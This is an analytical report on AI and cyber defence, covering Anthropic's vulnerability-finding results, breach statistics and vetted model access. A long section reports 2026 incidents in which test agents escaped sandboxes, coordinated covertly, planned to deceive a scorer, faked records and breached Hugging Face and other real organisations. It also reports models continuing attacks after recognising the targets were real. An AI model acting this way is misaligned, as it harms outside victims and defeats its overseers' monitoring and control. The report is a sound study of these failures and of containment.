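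Shostack + Friends Blog calculated a much lower figure, 17%, by dividing the number of serious flaws that Anthropic expected to confirm (3,900) by the total number of candidates it had in May (23,019). That calculation counts every minor flaw as a false report. By May, reviewers had checked some of the findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% of those but agreed with the rating for only 62%. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Exaggerated severity ratings make triage harder because urgent reports no longer stand out.

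Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, written in C. Of the five findings Mythos Preview produced in curl earlier in the year, three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. In November, Stenberg said he had received 45 more reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 of them, using Anthropic's scanner and other tools. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six, all of low severity.

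Only seven of the first 39 findings had become confirmed vulnerabilities. Curl is probably an unusually hard case, because people and tools have searched it for years and few easy flaws remain. Poireault also presents the November batch as an example of the trouble with unreviewed reports. A maintainer also applies a stricter standard than a security firm, because he has to decide whether a bug threatens anyone who uses the program as intended. The 94% figure is a fair measure of whether the models find real mistakes in code, but it greatly overstates their value to a project like curl, which has to read and answer every report.

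### Why companies did better than volunteers

Mosk mostly tracked large companies repairing their own products, whereas Garrity tracked Anthropic's reports to other people's open-source projects. The 217 fixes are only part of what Project Glasswing achieved, although Poireault's article implies they are the total. The ledger excludes what partners found in their own code, and Mozilla's repairs to a single version of Firefox number 271.

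A company that finds a flaw in its own program can assign an employee to fix it the same day, but an outsider who finds one in open-source software has to write to the maintainers, who may be a handful of volunteers, and wait. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) quotes Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses: "There's no one you can call." Some important projects have no maintainer at all. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

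The same difference may also appear in Mosk's data. Removing the Linux Foundation raises the estimated effect more than removing any of the other 12 Glasswing members, which means its disclosures grew less than those of the typical company. But it is only one organisation, and it differs from the others in many ways.

Claude Security offers a better comparison. It lets companies scan their own code with publicly available Claude models, not Mythos Preview, and suggests repairs. Anthropic reports that in its first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. At about the same time, open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The two totals cover different kinds of flaw, and Anthropic gives no severity for the 2,100. Still, control over the code seems to have affected the number of repairs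 more than access to the strongest model did. Anthropic also attributes much of the difference to that control.

### Real flaws found without Glasswing

Opus 4.7 was close to the frontier in May, so Claude Security does not show what smaller models can do. AISLE's record comes closer to showing that. Its own system had found the 95 CVEs in its benchmark, all in live projects. Anthropic's search had led to 230 CVEs by November, after reports to 680 projects. A CVE usually means that the software's maker, or another body with authority to issue one, has accepted that the flaw is real, so it is stronger evidence than a company's own count of possible flaws.

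The two systems cannot be ranked by these totals because they searched different projects for different lengths of time, and many of Anthropic's findings never received a CVE. AISLE's record shows that a well-built system can find real flaws in heavily searched software, even though AISLE is not among the partners Anthropic has named. The record is weaker evidence for small models alone, because AISLE's system can also use larger ones, and the company's cheap-model scanner could not reliably find most of the OpenSSL flaws that the system had found.

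IBM and Red Hat also report finding and fixing over 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries (Help Net Security, *Java library vulnerabilities*, 2026). They have not said which libraries, how severe the flaws were or how long the work took. IBM is a Glasswing partner and may have used Mythos Preview, so the result is weak evidence about which model such work needs. It is better evidence about repair, since the companies say they fixed every flaw in the total.

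### The job that now holds defenders back

In open-source software, the shortage is now mainly in triage and repair. Outside firms have reviewed about a sixth of Anthropic's candidate findings. Of the 6,009 they judged real, Anthropic has reported only 1,862 through the reviewed route. Some of the others were already known, but the company says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Projects have patched at most about an eighth of the findings they received.

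These figures help estimate r, the chance in the earlier formula that defenders fix a flaw they have found before attackers can use it. When both sides search equally well, better searching can eventually help defenders only if r is above one half. By September, Anthropic had reported about 2,300 findings that it had not withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Even if all 629 patches on the November dashboard were for those findings, projects would have patched only 27% of them after two months or more. So r appears to be well below one half, although it may be somewhat higher than 27% because some reports were false and projects may fix the most dangerous flaws first. It may also be lower, because users still have to install each patch and many confirmed flaws have not yet been reported.

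Finding still more flaws would therefore do little for these projects at present except lengthen the queue. A more capable model could help them more by writing better reports, ranking flaws correctly or producing reliable repairs. Mythos Preview's clearer reports at Cloudflare are a small sign of this. But experts in DARPA's contest rejected over a third of the machine-written patches that had passed automatic tests, so people will have to keep checking such patches for some time.

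Anthropic has begun to move some of this work to the projects. In October it released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort the findings themselves. It has also sent thousands of unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for all of its findings, which reduces its own backlog but leaves them with more to review. Companies that depend on the software are trying to add people instead. TechTarget describes Lightwell, the IBM and Red Hat programme behind the Java repairs, as a $5 billion effort involving 20,000 engineers. Chainguard, a smaller company, has promised $50 million and 100 engineers, and aims to act as a maintainer of last resort.

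Finding flaws could still be the slowest job at other organizations. A small supplier of hospital software, for example, may never have searched its code with any modern tool, and it would learn a great deal from a cheap model in a good harness. It is unclear which job is slowest for the large companies in Mosk's study, because their backlogs are unpublished.

An attacker who finds one usable flaw can exploit it without confirming thousands of others, writing a patch or persuading a volunteer to accept it. The backlog of unfixed flaws therefore becomes more dangerous as similar models spread, because an attacker may find a flaw that Anthropic has confirmed but nobody has fixed.

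Hellekson estimates that the largest American companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. One reason is that the patch often exists only for the newest version of a program, and upgrading can break other software that depends on the old version. Lightwell rewrites each fix for the older version that a customer already runs, so the customer can install it without upgrading. Companies outside the programme have to wait for the public release and then upgrade.

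## How data is actually stolen

While a hospital waits to install a patch, it is open to attackers who exploit software flaws. Many attackers instead log in with a password bought from another criminal, or phone the help desk and persuade someone to reset one. Records of past breaches show how common each method is, and so how much of the problem even a perfect tool for finding flaws could solve.

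### The attacker's first step

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's security firm Mandiant, summarises over 500,000 hours of the firm's investigations during 2025. The table gives the attacker's first step in cases where investigators could identify it.

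| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Deceptive email or other message | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deception in a live conversation, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Logging in with stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Using another attacker's earlier break-in | not given | 10% |

Flaws rank first in both columns, but more than two thirds of the breaches began in some other way. A tool that found every flaw would not have prevented those breaches, and some of the attackers it stopped would have tried another route.

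Stolen passwords matter more than the table suggests, because attackers also use them to move between machines after getting in. Verizon found that 39% of breaches involved credential abuse at some stage.

Verizon's column also leaves out breaches that began with an employee's mistake or misuse of access. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), insiders were responsible for 19% of healthcare breaches, and mistakes have been among the industry's main causes for as long as Verizon has kept track. A clerk who emails a patient's file to the wrong address exposes it without any attacker. Software flaws were the way into only 20% of healthcare breaches, phishing into 14%, and stolen credentials into 11%.

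Neither sample is random. Verizon combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, with bulk records of ransomware and extortion campaigns. It warns that ransomware may be over-represented and that classified breaches are less likely to appear. Mandiant's data covers only organisations that ask it to investigate, and it counts an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE number. Both miss breaches that nobody has noticed. The most skilled intruders are probably the best at staying hidden, so the records are weakest on the attackers for whom very capable defences might matter most. Compulsory reporting could reveal some of the missing cases, but Australia's scheme, which began in May 2025, covers only victims who pay a ransom.

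### Old flaws, new flaws and slow patching

Attackers may use a zero-day or a flaw that the victim could have patched years ago. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have used. Verizon reports that in 2025, 29% of the listed flaws came under attack before they were published. If attackers had used all the flaws equally often, zero-days would have started about 9% of breaches (0.29 × 0.31), but attackers clearly prefer some flaws to others. The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days in internet-facing business software.

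One of those three, in SAP NetWeaver, was exploited as both a zero-day and an N-day. Mandiant says that at least four groups probably used it before SAP released a patch in April 2025, and that six more used it afterwards. Instant patching would have stopped only the six later groups.

Many attacks use much older flaws. In the year to February 2026, attackers were detected using 991 of the flaws on CISA's list. Nearly half of those were used almost every day, and four fifths of that group dated from before 2024. The list is public, so defenders don't need AI to learn about these flaws.

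Organisations are nevertheless slow to patch listed flaws. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. They had partly fixed another 58% and left 16% untouched.

The growing number of flaws explains some of this. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares the situation to an economy in which prices rise while output stagnates, because warnings are multiplying but the capacity to act on them is not growing.

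There may also be a practical limit to how fast organisations can fix flaws. In every year from 2022 to 2025, between 60% and 70% of listed flaws were still open a week after scanners detected them, however mature the organisation. If attackers strike within that week, the chance of a fix in time (r in the earlier formula) can't be much above 0.4 for these organisations, even when the software's maker has a patch ready. Better flaw-finding on both sides can help defenders only if r is above 0.5.

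### What narrow detectors do

Narrow machine learning has long worked against the other routes. A simple phishing filter learns from past emails how often each clue appears in phishing and in ordinary mail. It then multiplies the odds:

odds of phishing = starting odds × (P₁ / Q₁) × (P₂ / Q₂) × …

Here P is the share of phishing emails that contain a clue, and Q is the share of ordinary emails that do. Using invented numbers, suppose one email in 100 is phishing, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. A message to a hospital doctor mentions her password, which 20% of phishing emails do but only 2% of ordinary ones, so the odds are multiplied by 10. It also links to a website less than a week old, which 30% of phishing emails do but only 0.1% of ordinary ones, so the odds are multiplied by 300. The odds that the message is phishing are now about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%, and the filter blocks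 it.

The filter does not understand what a password is, and it treats the clues as independent even though they often occur together. It works as long as attackers keep leaving the same clues. If this attacker had hijacked an old website instead, the second clue would be missing and the probability would be only about 7%, so the doctor would probably receive the email.

A malware classifier can apply the same method to a program, using clues such as which system functions it calls. An anomaly detector for logins learns each account's usual hours, devices and locations, and flags departures from them. With 100,000 logins a day and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms daily. Investigating each one would burden an analyst, but the system can ask those users for a second proof of identity instead. Because this takes them only a few seconds, the detector is much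 more useful despite its errors.

Breach records are a poor measure of how much email filters help, because a blocked email never becomes a breach. In Mandiant's investigations, email phishing fell from 22% of first steps in 2022 to 6% in 2025. Better filters could explain the drop, but Mandiant does not credit them, and phishing's share in Verizon's data stayed at 16%. Some attackers may have switched to voice phishing, which grew over the same period and which email filters don't cover. Mandiant considers live deception much harder for automated controls to stop.

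Verizon describes a similar shift inside networks. As defenders got better at detecting Cobalt Strike, a tool popular with intruders, attackers turned to the remote-control programs that IT departments use. In the more complex intrusions, use of such programs rose by 240% in a year, while use of conventional backdoors fell by 27%. This suggests detection works well enough to change attackers' behaviour, though Verizon does not say how much of that detection relies on machine learning.

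When an attacker uses a legitimate program, a malware classifier has little to detect, so the defender has to notice that the wrong person is using it. Critics of narrow tools say this kind of judgement takes broad knowledge. But sometimes a simple rule is enough. For example, a hospital that uses one remote-control program can block all the others.

Simple statistics can also help defenders decide what to patch first. Verizon and a research partner tracked about 1,000 flaws over six years, recording how long ago each was last exploited and whether attackers used it again in the next 30 days. The chance of another attack halved after about 30 days without one, halved again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. A hospital with more flaws than it can patch could start with those attacked recently. The pattern depends partly on how many exploits attackers can maintain at once, and Verizon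 warns that AI could change that.

### The case for basics first

In June 2026, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reported that several experts think companies can protect themselves without the most advanced models. Phil Venables, an investor and former head of security at Google Cloud, said that a company without access to Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on its code and still be alarmed by how many flaws it found. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC put the fundamentals first: tighter control over who can access which data, better account management, and a better process for dealing with flaws.

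The breach records largely support this advice, because so many attackers use old flaws, stolen passwords and deception. But the three experts giving it have an interest in it. Venables invests in security companies, Adamski advises clients on security, and AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, sells a system that doesn't depend on any one model. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, draws a similar lesson from Verizon's data in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), but it publishes the basic controls it recommends.

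Venables argues that a company can do without the very newest model. This doesn't make a case for narrow tools, because GPT, Claude Opus and Gemini are general models, and their best versions were at or near the frontier when he spoke.

The basics are also hard to carry out. Organisations have known for decades that they should patch promptly, but they got slower at it in 2025. A general model could do some of the dull work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it repaired the settings on Greg Brockman's website. But OpenAI had already made that model publicly available, so this is a reason to use existing models rather than build more capable ones.

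### Whether AI will change the pattern

Past breaches may be a poor guide to attacks by much more capable AI. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

AI was mostly helping attackers do familiar things faster when Verizon and Anthropic studied how they used it. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic acted against 793 users who sought help with malicious hacking. The median user asked about 15 techniques from a standard catalogue. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare, meaning the catalogue listed at most one known program that used them. Of the help these users sought with getting into a network, 44% was for phishing, yet phishing's share of actual breaches barely changed.

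These data cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught using its models, so they leave out anyone running an open-weight model privately. A count of individual techniques can also hide changes in how attackers combine them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported what Verizon calls the first documented state-sponsored espionage campaign executed largely by AI. Verizon notes that in the more novel cases, attackers link several stages of an attack or let an AI agent make decisions about the targets. A defender who recognises every step of such an attack might still have too little time to respond.

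The first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit came in May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, a second check at login, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The group planned to attack many victims, but its own errors probably interfered. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and a patch followed.

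HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that the flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which traditional automated tools might miss. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) adds that Google did not identify the model and does not believe it was Gemini. The case is strong evidence that criminals can use AI to develop zero-day exploits, but it doesn't show that they need a frontier model. Two-factor authentication, a basic control, could not protect a company from a flaw in the authentication itself, but keeping the tool off the public internet might have done so.

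According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, the same Google report also describes state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia using AI for vulnerability research and other purposes. Verizon also lists VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days and that came to light in December 2025.

There is less evidence about speed. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release, claims that AI has shortened attacks from months to hours, but the Anthropic data count techniques and don't measure time. Endigest, an automated summary of Mandiant's findings, gives the mean time to exploit a flaw as minus seven days, which means that attacks start, on average, before defenders can patch. A few zero-days that attackers used secretly for months could account for much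 of that average, so it doesn't show that most flaws are attacked that early.

Attackers have also become faster without advanced AI. One group often breaks in and hands its access to another, such as a ransomware gang. SecurityWeek reports that the median time before this handover fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In many cases the first group may have installed the second group's malware automatically. Defenders could respond within 22 seconds only if managers had approved the response in advance.

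More recent evidence does not yet show a surge in successful exploits. Thomas Mosk's study of Project Glasswing, which covers records up to October 2026, found no large change in how many of the members' flaws attackers exploited.

### A small firm and the maker of an operating system

A small firm and the maker of its operating system should draw different conclusions from these records. Firms with fewer than 1,000 employees made up about 96% of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew. Attackers often pick them because they have a leaked password or an unpatched device facing the internet, not because of who they are. A small firm that used a frontier model to find a zero-day in its operating system would usually still have to wait for the maker to fix it.

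The firm would gain more from installing patches promptly, using phishing-resistant logins and keeping backups where intruders can't reach them. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now systematically attack backups so that victims can't recover without paying. A small firm without the staff for this work could pay a supplier to do it, but would then depend on that supplier's security too. Third parties were involved in 55% of the small-business breaches in Verizon's data.

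A single flaw in the operating system can expose millions of customers, who all depend on its maker to repair it. Well-funded attackers have good reason to search its code for flaws with the best model they can get, and the frequency of password theft doesn't reduce that threat. The maker therefore has a much stronger case than the small firm for using a frontier model, alongside safer programming languages and older tools. The small firm can benefit without access to the model, as long as it installs the patches.

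## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded what they were allowed to do

A company that uses a frontier model to search its own code for flaws is also running a system that can break into computers. Several such systems did so without permission in 2026. In the best-documented cases, developers had set the systems a hacking exercise, and the systems went on to attack real organisations outside it. These cases are the most direct evidence about the risk in the trade-off, that very capable AI will escape human oversight.

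### What OpenAI asked its agents to do

An *agent* here is a copy of a model running in a harness that lets it use a computer and choose its own next step. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and of a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Under the instructions, agents could use only that flaw and would fail if they got the flag another way. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' maximum ability.

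Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the named flaw, and OpenAI writes in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. Some agents had budgets large enough to keep trying for days.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off environment without internet access. But agents sometimes have to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them all use one internal store of software packages. The agents used this store first to communicate with each other and then to get out of their environments.

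### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment beyond free use of its models. OpenAI set the dates that they could investigate, agreed with them on seven questions to answer, and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

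On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in a package store that other agents were also using. It asked them for ideas in the name of a new folder, and others found it and replied in folder names of their own. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched were using the store as a message board and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

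Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. One agent with a large budget divided the work among hundreds of others. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but might give the other agents useful information.

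The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face login tokens that people had left exposed online and posted them on the board. The next day it uploaded a dataset that extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and a second agent ran commands on them. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. The attack faded early on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at the same moment for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

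Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' written reasoning supports his claim about motive. An automatic classifier found that 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour were looking for information about the scorer or access to it. But the reasoning also shows that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined in.

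A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and did not take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. None tried to alert a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

### Who noticed, and with what tools

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent and said it had gone to the police, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over part of its research systems. While investigating, the staff found stolen Hugging Face logins, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

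Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. The table draws on the technical report.

| Date | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | One team saw some of this, but the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board in early July |
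| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store and probed the network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw that the agents had used |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Had restarted its hacking tests the day before |

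Hugging Face's responders used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead of a frontier model to work out what had happened, and reconstructed about 17,600 events. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they did this because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish responders from attackers. Running GLM 5.2 on the company's own hardware also kept the logs, which contained stolen logins, inside the company.

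GLM 5.2 had scored less than half of Claude Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench, so the case shows that a model much weaker at attacking can still be useful for investigating attacks. But GLM 5.2 is a general model, and reconstructing an attack is a different job from catching one in progress, so the case is not evidence for narrow tools.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations, the first in April. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises set up by an outside firm. Anthropic had told them that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm.

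In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In every run, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's logins to gain further access. Early on, the model had noted in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

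In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

None of these attacks needed rare skill. The models used weak passwords and other well-known security flaws, whereas OpenAI's agents had used zero-days to get out of their test environment. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

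### How often this happens

Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say how many runs had a working internet connection, and a run without one could not have gone wrong in this way. Four of the six also came from the same exercise, so the six were not independent.

Even a rate that low would matter because developers run so many agents. If each run independently had a one in 23,500 chance of ending in a real break-in, 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of producing at least one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. Agents that share discoveries are more dangerous than this calculation implies, because hundreds of agents can use what one finds.

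Controlled tests give better estimates of how often agents exceed their permissions. The UK's AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, so about one run in twelve included at least one. In a later set of simulated tests, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

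The comparison suggests that the danger grew with the newer model. But a model completes an attack only if it both tries and has the skill to succeed, so Sol may have tried more often than its figure shows. Two models are also too few to predict how the next one will behave. In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model stopped, which hints at the opposite pattern, though the company warns against concluding much from three cases.

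Known incidents are also a poor guide to how many have occurred. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and has called on developers to log them systematically. Until they do, the public record will consist mainly of cases that a victim noticed or a developer chose to look for.

### What human oversight consists of

Suppose a hospital lets an agent write and test a patch for its X-ray program. People can control the agent in four main ways. *Permissions* determine which files and accounts it can use. *Isolation* keeps it on a copy of the program, away from the hospital's network. With *monitoring*, a person or another model reads its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. With *review*, someone has to approve a risky step before the agent takes it.

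All four fell short at OpenAI. The agents could leave messages for one another using only their ordinary permission to install software. Isolation failed because the package store could reach the internet, even though the agents could not. OpenAI monitored reasoning mainly in employees' use of coding agents, so it missed the plans that the agents in these tests were openly writing down. It also had not applied the automatic reviewer it offers customers to these tests. Early experiments on records of the incident suggest that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

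OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A response within an hour would have been fast enough in July, but might not be if an agent already holds an administrator's password.

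Monitoring depends on honest records, but the agents worked hard to falsify theirs. Wijk and colleagues found small faked results in about 7% of the records they examined. The agents faked actions and results but not their written reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to see it. A model that expected people to read its reasoning might write something different. OpenAI has also said that Astra's reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

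The amount of text is another limit. The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in deliberately bland terms. The investigators found no sign that the model lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

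### Skill, persistence or a badly built test

The behaviour began in ordinary work, before the exercise in which OpenAI told its agents to hack and removed the filters. In May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to break into the package store to reach them, although nobody had mentioned hacking.

Training seems to have made such behaviour more likely. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had excessive privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a reward, as it would have for solving the task properly. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings beyond the permitted bounds increasingly often during a training run that helped produce the research model.

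That model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. This suggests that its training in persistence and teamwork played a role, not just its size. The evidence would be stronger if the published accounts included how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched. Impossible tasks clearly contributed too. They made up 22% of the benchmark, counting only those that no model had solved, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

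Persistence and impossible tasks therefore explain fairly well why the agents looked for a way round the rules. Their hacking skill explains why they got past OpenAI's defences, but Anthropic's cases show that modest skill is enough when access is open and the target is poorly defended. General ability mattered in less obvious ways. The agents read a research paper to guess how they would be graded, inferred that Hugging Face might hold relevant data, and organised hundreds of workers.

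### Whether a narrower system would have been safer

Each agent had the narrow task of attacking one program through one flaw. The agents' authority was also meant to be narrow, but ordinary software enforced the limits. Such software has flaws, and OpenAI had given the task to systems that were good at finding them.

An agent trained only on hacking might not have thought to look for clues at Hugging Face. It would still have had the skill to break out of the package store and the same reason to try. Nobody has tested such an agent under these conditions, but narrow training seems to be weak protection when the skill it teaches is hacking.

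A read-only scanner, such as AISLE's nano-analyzer described earlier, passes files to a model and collects a list of suspected flaws. In this setup the model cannot run a program, log in anywhere or send a message, so even the July research model could not have used it to attack Hugging Face. This protection does not depend on the model's goals. The scanner could still overlook a flaw, and anyone who stole its list would learn the hospital's weak points, but those dangers are much smaller than an AI intruder acting on its own.

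A scanner that never runs the program is less accurate, because it lacks the crash test that confirms memory errors. Defenders could run that test separately, using a simple program on a machine that has no network connection and shares no services with other agents. Other jobs need more authority. An agent that installs patches has to be able to change the hospital's servers, however it was trained.

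### Whether better containment is enough

Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had false information about where they were, and a prompt stating which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the models' actions. OpenAI likewise stresses that its agents ran without the protections its customers get. In its early experiments, the instructions and harness from its commercial coding product cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold.

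Some of this is convincing. Connecting thousands of skilled hacking agents to one shared service and leaving an internet connection open were avoidable mistakes. OpenAI has since cut off most outside connections, put two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk work, and extended its monitoring. These are ordinary security measures that would hinder any kind of attacker.

But OpenAI had already tried to repair the package store once. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt version came online, then used a previously unknown flaw in it. OpenAI estimated in hindsight what the new safeguards would have caught, and the outside investigators were not asked to check those estimates. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents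 improve.

OpenAI calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks and plans to change how it trains them, so it does not treat containment as the only problem. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

Both companies also stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also mentions a temporary halt in training. OpenAI shut down the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. It later paused training of its most capable models and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

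A developer can isolate a test almost completely because nothing in it has to touch the outside world. But an agent that is supposed to disconnect intruders or repair servers at a hospital needs real access to the hospital's systems, so the staff have to rely much more on how the agent behaves.

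## Reserving the most capable models for vetted defenders

Giving only vetted defenders access to a highly capable model is a compromise between releasing it to everyone and not building it. This gives defenders a head start on attackers. The value of that head start depends on how long it lasts and who can use the model.

### How vetted access works

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now calls the programme Daybreak. Ordinary customers can use most of the same general models, but with several layers of protection. OpenAI trains each model to decline harmful hacking requests, filters users' requests, and looks for patterns of abuse afterwards. It removes some of these layers for approved users.

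Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants must pass a government ID check and sign in with a physical security key. The key makes an approved account hard to steal, but it doesn't stop an applicant who is dishonest from the start. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

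Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is for most defensive work, and Red, which only organisations can apply for, covers advanced tasks such as building exploits. OpenAI listed these arrangements at the end of November:

| Model | Ordinary customers | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
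| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

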